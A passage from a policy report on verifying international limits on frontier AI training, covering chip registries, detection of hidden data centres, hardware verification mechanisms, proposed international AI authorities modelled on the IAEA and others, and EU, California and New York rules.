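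Other evidence supports Foster's account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The association's stronger point is that nobody has tried such a system on millions of chips owned by people who may not want to be found. Even a working system would show only where the chips were, so a treaty that limited training would need further checks on how they were used.

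Inspectors can still track chips when a treaty's compute threshold falls, because they follow every chip individually. But tracking depends on chip production remaining limited to a small number of producers. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari estimates that production could spread enough to weaken controls by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

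### Looking for undeclared data centres

Registries that start now will not reveal chips bought years ago. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It is evidently much easier to learn who owns a chip than which building it is in. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it had identified housed only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total.

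Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a determined inspectorate could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that about a million chips might remain untraceable, which gives a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster.

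Inspectors can search for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kind of cooling as hotels and offices. Electricity records show a data centre as a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and inspectors need the power company to hand over the data. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often this method raises a false alarm.

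| Size of site | Power | Prospects of finding it if nobody is hiding it | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Much harder | 29 days |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 289 days |

The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, as Larkfield's do. A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break Scher and colleagues' proposed ban within a month. Their monitoring limit of 16 H100 chips is about a six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find. Smaller sites are also more numerous. An older estimate puts between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate could visit every site above 10 megawatts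 but could hardly visit every one above 0.1 megawatts.

Deliberate concealment further lowers the chance of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say it could allow even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents to go unnoticed.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show what is detectable but not what is undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do much better. Their paper also leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and how to respond to violations.

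Insiders may be the best source of evidence on small sites. Builders, engineers and accountants know things that satellites cannot detect, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that whistleblower programmes have worked in other sensitive industries. However, a smaller site has fewer people who could come forward. If the registry worked, no new chips could go missing after the agreement began, so the search would at least not grow.

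### Which mechanisms exist

Some of these tools may not be available when a treaty's drafters need them. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they were to use. Some appear in more than one category because they have both an easy version and a more ambitious one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, customs data, on-site inspection, export controls |
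| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by software |
| Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters of operations, proof of training, off-switches built into chips |
| Only a concept | Training runs that start only if several governments approve them cryptographically |

The methods in the top half mostly suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. A treaty between rivals needs more of the methods in the bottom half, because each side expects the other to be able to tamper with its own hardware. On-site inspection is the main exception, since it is available now and suits treaties, but it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot watch a thousand data centres around the clock.

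Nvidia's H100 chip already counts the operations it performs, but its engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. One proposed replacement would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, although Ansari suspects that 40,000 are too few to protect a block against skilled attackers. Time is a greater difficulty than space, because development would take between 18 months and four years, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

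Chips may not need to be tamper-proof. Ansari would accept chips that show signs of tampering, because inspectors could then examine a random sample. A state might alter a few chips in a laboratory without leaving evidence, but it would struggle to do the same to thousands. The exception would be a weakness introduced at the factory, which would affect every chip in the batch.

These ratings are one author's reading of the published research, and secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. They also barely cover devices outside the chip, which may be quicker to build.

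### Schemes that combine several methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an entire agreement:

- **Features inside the chip** would record what it ran, in a form that the owner could not alter.
- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors** would measure quantities such as power use, and a separate group of trusted chips would repeat samples of the work.
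- **Whistleblower programmes** would reward and protect staff who report violations.
- **Interviews** would look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts.
- **Intelligence agencies** would go on collecting information by their usual means.

The staff-based methods and intelligence work could start soonest because they need no new technology. The hardware methods could eventually give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get around them until researchers solve many problems.

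A second layer is worth having only where it covers a weak point. A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice, so the strength of the whole scheme is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time. The cheat builds the data centre, and the scheme is worth 30 per cent. If whistleblowers would independently reveal half of such sites, the chance rises to

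1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65 per cent.

Better checks on declared training would not have raised it. The two methods also have to fail for different reasons. Two devices from the same supplier might share a fault, but satellite images and a report from an unhappy engineer probably would not.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on hardware outside the AI chip. A modern AI chip is so complex that nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it, and its makers guard the design closely. A network device can be much simpler. Rival states could build one together in an older factory and inspect it thoroughly, perhaps within months if they made a serious effort.

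Their central proposal is a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Larkfield's own data centre would produce hashes of everything its chips processed, using either security features already on some chips or the new network devices. Larkfield would later send the full data, encrypted, to the neutral centre, where a program would confirm that it matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the result. This would keep Larkfield's weights hidden from the other government and the test questions hidden from Larkfield, which might otherwise use them to cheat.

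The two schemes differ in how much they rely on evidence from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing and interviews as full layers, although they admit that the effectiveness of both is uncertain. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement on its own, but useful as a parallel check that states can set up quickly. Past secret programmes give some support to both views, since insiders exposed some and kept others quiet for years.

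In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even then. In late November 2026 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, still described verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing research and testing.

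### Secrets, sovereignty and surveillance

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects AI to raise the same problem, because any access that reassures one side may expose something the other side values, such as a model's weights.

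The usual reply is that inspectors can learn whether a company complied without seeing its secrets. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). MIRI suggests that AI systems could carry out some inspections without passing on the information they examined. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But the partners in that pilot were willing, and Baker and colleagues see reasons to think a skilled attacker could break current versions of the technology.

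Daley adds that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. If the parties respond by restricting the records, some doubt remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more inspections. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was in 1963. Governments could begin with less sensitive information. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a list of data centres reveals far less than a model's weights. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's scientific advisers similarly think that states could start by tracking computing power and add hardware checks later.

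Countries that import their chips have more to fear from a remote off-switch than from an inspector, because for now the United States would most likely control the switch. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, but Ansari found no detailed design for such a system. Keeping monitoring separate from control is simpler. The Chip Security Act avoids language that suggests mandatory off-switches and leaves more intrusive measures for later study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Inspections still require a state to admit foreigners to important sites, so Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment.

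People inside these countries worry about surveillance too. Records of computing use can reveal what a company is developing or whom a newspaper is investigating, and an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (May 2025), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer criticised the Chip Security Act more broadly, arguing that location tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. The CAIS Action Fund answers that AI chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location check would add little. This addresses the technical burden better than the privacy concern, since a government cannot locate a chip from its temperature reading.

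Baker and colleagues offer a better answer by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips, which would exclude private individuals and nearly all companies. The Chip Security Act likewise excludes consumer hardware. But a lower threshold protects fewer people and organisations. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100 chips, so a university laboratory with two eight-chip servers would come under international monitoring when it bought a third.

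## Designs for an international authority

Most proposals for international oversight would create a new body to employ inspectors, choose which sites they visit and decide when a limit on computing power should change. The proposals differ on whether this body should advise governments, judge their laws, inspect companies or halt dangerous work, and on how many countries should have a vote.

### The kinds of institution

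*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments might create. The least intrusive is a scientific commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It would report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. The commission could give governments an agreed set of facts, but it could not make them act. It would also have had little to summarise in 2023, when research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin. By comparison, the IPCC assessment cited in the paper had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

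A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead review national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does, or send in inspectors, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. More intrusive checks are harder for governments to agree on. Standards also take a long time to negotiate, and a model at the frontier when talks begin may be out of date when they end.

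Lewis Ho and colleagues also considered a partnership that would buy or build advanced AI for countries that lack it, and a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Neither would have power over developers. The partnership would risk spreading dangerous technology, since AI that can find and repair weaknesses in a power grid could also help someone attack it. The safety project would depend on companies for access to their models, and it might hire away the safety researchers those companies need.

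Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals into seven models.

| Model | Existing example | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Give governments a common account of the risks | Disputed science, and data that companies keep private |
| Political consensus | OECD, G7, G20 | Agree on principles | Weak compromises that bind nobody |
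| Coordination of regulation | ICAO | Set common standards and help countries apply them | Slow, and governments need a reason to join |
| Enforcement | IAEA | Inspect, license and restrict | Governments may refuse such close oversight |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Warn of incidents and coordinate the reaction | May act after the harm is done |
| Joint research | CERN | Pool money, talent and computing power | Leaks, and no control over outsiders |
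| Sharing of benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Widen access to AI | May spread dangerous abilities |

Joint research becomes far more intrusive if everyone else has to stop. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, later a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with a global ban on large training runs elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a similar plan by Tolga Bilge, which would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbid anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's 100-day run would be illegal even for the laboratory. A monopoly would end the race between companies, but a government that lost confidence in the people running the monopoly would have no other supplier. Daniel Dewey, who suggested an international monopoly on hazardous AI development,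 conceded that it might be politically impossible.

Maas and Villalobos also warn that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations can underestimate how much international politics has changed. Governments now often prefer to adapt existing bodies, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Advocates of a new authority therefore have to explain why governments would join it.

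### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, with trade restrictions as the means of enforcement. AI developers would apply to their own governments for licences, under standards the organisation had developed with national regulators. The organisation would check whether each government had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them.

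As an example of such standards, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Larkfield would need one licence for its model and another for itself. The owner of the 10,000 chips it rents would need a licence for the data centre and could not rent chips to an unlicensed firm.

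Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop exporting chips to that country. If Larkfield's country lost its certificate, Larkfield would lose customers abroad and perhaps its supply of chips, even if its own safety record was perfect. Every company would therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

Governments often leave others to punish treaty violations, because punishing is costly. A stricter version of the plan would address this by making the trade bans a condition of certification. Each member would write the bans into its own law, so sparing an offender would take political effort. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch. It might also unravel if a few large markets left.

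Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that comply with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of the fall in accidents, and a country can adopt rules against money laundering without stopping much of it.

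The comparison with aviation is also limited because aircraft are easier to control at a border. Officials can refuse an aircraft permission to land, but if an engineer downloaded a model from an uncertified country and used it to design a pump, customs officers could not tell by inspecting the pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Their plan also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

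The proposal leaves the organisation's legal form open. A UN agency may not be the best choice, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree about AI regulation and some might use the organisation to learn about rival companies. It could instead be an independent non-profit, like ICANN, which manages internet domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and charities, like Gavi. Its board would include technical experts and representatives of civil society and of countries with and without frontier developers. The board could be modelled on the IAEA's, which reserves seats for whichever countries have the most advanced nuclear technology at the time.

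Certifying countries also protects secrets, because only Larkfield's own government would inspect the company. But the organisation still needs technical knowledge to write good standards. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the organisation would have to know this to set its threshold correctly, but the developer's government would not want rivals to find out. The government could recommend a lower threshold without giving its reasons, as states sometimes share intelligence with the IAEA without revealing their sources, but other members would have less reason to trust the recommendation.

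### An agency backed by control of chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies more on controlling chips than on controlling access to markets. An International AI Agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, and monitor national rules for frontier developers. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

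Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would start with evaluations and develop common safeguards through the international AI summits. Monitoring would follow, and then trial inspections of data centres. The process could take decades.

Chips give the agency strong leverage because countries need them to run AI on a large scale as well as to train it. It has less leverage over China, which is developing its own chips. Belfield's plan also includes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would train frontier models together. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase. China might doubt the agency's neutrality while the agency's main supporters were building frontier AI without Chinese involvement.

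The plan assumes that frontier training will keep getting larger. In 2024 Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. Only a few companies or governments could pay for that. But the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling, so controlling chips would restrain the newest models for longer than it would prevent people from reproducing an older dangerous ability.

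### A pause that depends on test results

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let development continue until testing gave a reason to stop it. Safety institutes from the member countries would set a compute threshold. Public testers would examine any model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the developer's home government would have to make it pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China to take part. Unlike Miotti and Bilge, they make no exception for an international laboratory.

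Larkfield could therefore start its 100-day run and might finish it without interruption. This makes the treaty easier to accept than a ban, but much depends on the tests. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, therefore recommends tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would need great care, but a treaty that requires rival governments to stop valuable projects needs evidence of that quality.

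The institutes are also part of their governments. Each might have to test its own country's most sensitive models, because no government would readily show them to foreigners, and the other institutes would have to accept its findings. China had no official safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese institutions divided similar work among themselves. The proposal has no budget and no voting rule for when institutes disagree. It suggests an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but each government would remain responsible for enforcing a pause at home. Scholefield and colleagues favour trade and a share in the benefits of AI as incentives to join.

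### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping dangerous development before any test reveals a danger. The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, which would appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. Both governments would have to agree to any new policy, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement from day to day. The Council's members would fund the regular budget. They could invite other countries to join discussions, but not to vote.

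The case for starting with the United States and China is that neither can achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They expect most other countries to follow two such powerful states, attracted by security and by access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Sanctions could pressure the rest, and only members could own or run AI chips on a scale that required supervision.

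Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI agreement could cover Taiwan in the same way.

If the two governments disagree, the existing limit stays in force. Developers can then do more within it as algorithms improve, unless the agreement's restrictions on research work perfectly. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council must also approve inspections of suspicious sites, so as Article III is worded, the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Sichuan. Scher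 and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each country continue to monitor the other through its own intelligence services.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the same limits on training and unmonitored chips and differs mainly in who makes the decisions.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
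| Council | United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Ordinary decisions | Consensus | Majority |
| Choice of director-general | Consensus | Two-thirds majority |
| Inspection of a suspicious site | Approval by the Council | Majority of the Council |
| Other countries | May take part in discussions by invitation | One vote each in an annual conference |
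| Budget | Paid by Council members | Paid by all members, on a scale derived from the UN's |

In the draft treaty's council of 15, the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent members. They would also have exactly the two-thirds needed to appoint a director-general. Only ten members would need to be present for a vote, so six could be enough to change a compute threshold. The new agency would have 30 days to object to a declared training run and could extend that period without limit. It could carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

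Smaller countries would have much more influence under these rules, but the two governments that matter most would have less reason to sign. The United States would lose its lead in AI under either text. The draft treaty would also let a group of countries without frontier developers decide how American companies may train their models.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also acknowledge that it would impose costs on industry, might expose secrets and could help authoritarian governments, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. They propose to build up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to increase trust.

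### How far the nuclear comparison holds

All these designs borrow something from the control of nuclear technology. Much of that control is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should then have 520 kilograms. If inspectors measure 517, the difference is 3 kilograms. Measurement error might explain the difference, but the operator has to account for it.

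The same sum can't detect the theft of software. If a thief copies Larkfield's weights, the company still has its file, and the copy works as well as the original. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a paper for the United Nations University, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) note that people can distribute a released model cheaply across borders and copy it to other computers. Uranium is much harder to obtain because someone has to mine it and enrich it in large plants, and a stolen kilogram will be missing from the owner's stock.

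Chips are easier to track than software because a registry can account for each one. Belfield argues that they are also, in one respect, easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the production of AI chips have between one and three.

Counting chips helps control the training of models far more than their use, which takes only a few chips. The nuclear comparison therefore works fairly well for a rule on large training runs but poorly for a rule on who may possess a finished model.

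An AI agency would also face different politics from the IAEA. Trager and colleagues observe that the countries with nuclear weapons had a common interest in preventing others from getting them. Under the NPT, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of countries without such weapons. An AI agency would have to monitor the leading AI countries, because the frontier developers are there. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. If an AI agency did the same, the United States and China could each veto resolutions about their own AI.

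Nuclear oversight took decades to build. The IAEA opened in 1957, agreed on its first safeguards document in 1961 and became central to non-proliferation only with the NPT in 1968. It received much stronger verification powers in 1997. By contrast, the draft treaty gives countries 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site.

The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left. How good that record looks depends on how much harm a single failure would do. A similar record would be a considerable success in controlling AI that could help with ordinary cyberattacks. For people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, one failure would be too many, which is why Scher and colleagues want a stronger commitment than the NPT's.

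Hausenloy and Dennis conclude that governments cannot "copy-paste" any existing institution to deal with frontier AI, because each falls short in enforcement, speed or relevance. They advise the UN to concentrate on norms and consensus, since it lacks the expertise to regulate the technology itself. In September 2026 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued that the world has governed global risks before. Üzümcü's former organisation, for example, inspects sites and monitors the destruction of stockpiles under a treaty with 193 parties.

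These views can be reconciled. The chemical weapons treaty shows that rival governments can accept inspections, but not how to inspect something that anyone can copy. Hausenloy and Dennis themselves recommend combining elements of several institutions, and Maas and Villalobos cite a similar suggestion. The IAEA's advisory missions, which assess whether a country is ready to regulate a nuclear programme safely, may be a better model for AI than its system for tracking nuclear material. The missions resemble the reviews of national regulators that Trager and colleagues propose.

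### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, but AI from abroad can harm them, and an international authority could restrict what they buy and build. Their objections to such an authority concern access to the technology and influence over the rules.

A ban based on training compute would preserve some of the present inequality between countries. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, existing models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP could stay in use, but a country that had not yet trained such a model could not train one. Further training would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, which might prevent that country from thoroughly adapting a foreign model to its own languages. The NPT also separates countries that had nuclear weapons by its cutoff date from those that did not, though its preamble says that all parties should have the benefits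 of peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues likewise want to preserve access to safe AI, but poorer countries would probably ask for a firmer promise.

Under a certification system, a small country with no AI industry worth regulating and no engineers to staff a regulator could still lose access to foreign markets and chips if it lacked a certificate. Trager and colleagues would let the International AI Organization monitor firms for governments that asked it to, while those governments kept the power to punish the firms. Aviation offers a precedent. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its officials, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

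Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for a country to import chips, because exporters such as the United States also apply other tests. A government could therefore pay for a regulator, accept foreign standards and still not get the chips. An agreement that guaranteed certified countries a minimum supply would be better for them, though exporters would lose some freedom to use chip sales to apply diplomatic pressure.

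The partnership that Lewis Ho and colleagues describe could widen access directly by negotiating lower prices, as Gavi does for vaccines, or by paying for models that work well in neglected languages. But a cheap model is of little use to a clinic without reliable internet access or trained staff, so Ho and colleagues question whether the partnership would do more for poor countries than other development aid.

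Sharing can also benefit the countries that share. Maas and Villalobos describe an argument by Stafford and Trager that a clear leader in AI can offer its technology to countries far behind if they agree not to race. The followers get useful AI sooner, and the leader keeps its position. The exchange may be reasonable, but a government that accepts it gives up the chance to become a leader and would want to know what happens if the supply stops.

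Maas and Villalobos cite critics who see a "paradox of participation", in which organisers invite people from poorer countries to take part in AI governance but do not provide the money or reforms that would let them affect the result. A seat on the board of the International AI Organization could present the same problem if the member had no technical staff of its own. Hausenloy and Dennis want the UN to support low- and middle-income countries in these negotiations, and to hold worldwide consultations on how much risk from AI is acceptable, since people everywhere would bear that risk and do not need engineering expertise to answer the question.

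The usual argument for a small group is speed. Two governments can change a limit in days, while a conference of nearly 200 might take years. A treaty could divide the work, leaving urgent technical limits to a small council and giving every member state a vote on the budget, the sharing of benefits and the council's composition. The draft treaty comes close to this, but it gives the elected members of its council a majority in votes on technical limits, which the United States and China would probably resist.

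Lewis Ho and colleagues warn that a club of like-minded countries can decide quickly but may find it harder to recruit others afterwards. A country that has cheap electricity and took no part in the negotiations could offer to host developers who want to avoid the club's rules. Its refusal to join would matter little while chips came from a few firms in member countries, but much more once it could buy them elsewhere.

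## National and EU rules compared with the proposals

No international authority can yet stop a company from training a model, so developers answer to national governments and the EU. Those governments have adopted most of the milder measures in the proposals, such as published safety plans and incident reports. The EU, the United States and China do not require a company to get approval before a training run, and none of them limits the size of a run.

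The first row of the table combines the strongest requests on each point from different proposers. The last row covers a bill that Congress has not passed.

| | Approval before training | Approval before release | Government testing | Outside audit | Incident reports | Power to stop a model | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | ControlAI: yes | ControlAI: yes | Amodei: yes, mandatory | Altman in 2023: yes | Blumenthal and Hawley: yes | ControlAI: yes, including deletion | ControlAI: prosecution |
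| EU AI Act | No, but notification | No | The Commission may test | Outside testing under a voluntary code | Yes | Yes, including recall | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Within 15 days | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but registration | No | No | No | Within 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
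| China | No | In practice, for public services | Officials may test the service | Optional | Under general cybersecurity rules | Yes, by suspending the service | Fines under other laws |
| US order and Accord, 2026 | No | No | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Promised by six companies | No duty | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | No, but registration | No | Left to licensed verifiers | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yes, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day; prison for defying an emergency order |

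### The EU AI Act

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training compute exceeds a threshold, which Larkfield's 100-day run would cross. Larkfield would then also have to test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user might, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

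Larkfield would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model would cross the threshold, which could be before training had gone far. The Act does not require permission for training, so the Commission could not refuse it at that point.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. A company that signs its safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds those limits and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days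 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries and damage to property.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bars companies from releasing dangerous models, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether it has kept to that limit. Signing the code is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet their legal duties under the Act and show in some other way that they do.

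The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through its public interface or source code, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, including those with no sales, such as Larkfield, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger companies. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

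Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If an AI case took as long, the developer might have replaced the model several times before it ended. The Commission could order restrictions on a model sooner than it could impose a fine, but it would first need evidence that the model was dangerous, and by then people would be using it. The Act also places few duties on a company that keeps a model entirely for its own engineers, because most duties begin when a provider puts the model on the market.

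### California, New York and Illinois

California and New York both considered laws much closer to the proposals before settling on transparency requirements. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits and a means of shutting the model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

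A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Every three months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, which is more than the EU requires for models that never reach the market. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

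SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable without specifying what it has to promise. The attorney general can sue a developer that says it will test whether its model helps with biological weapons and then skips the test, but has much less basis for suing one whose framework is vague. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so bad publicity may deter a large company more than the fine.

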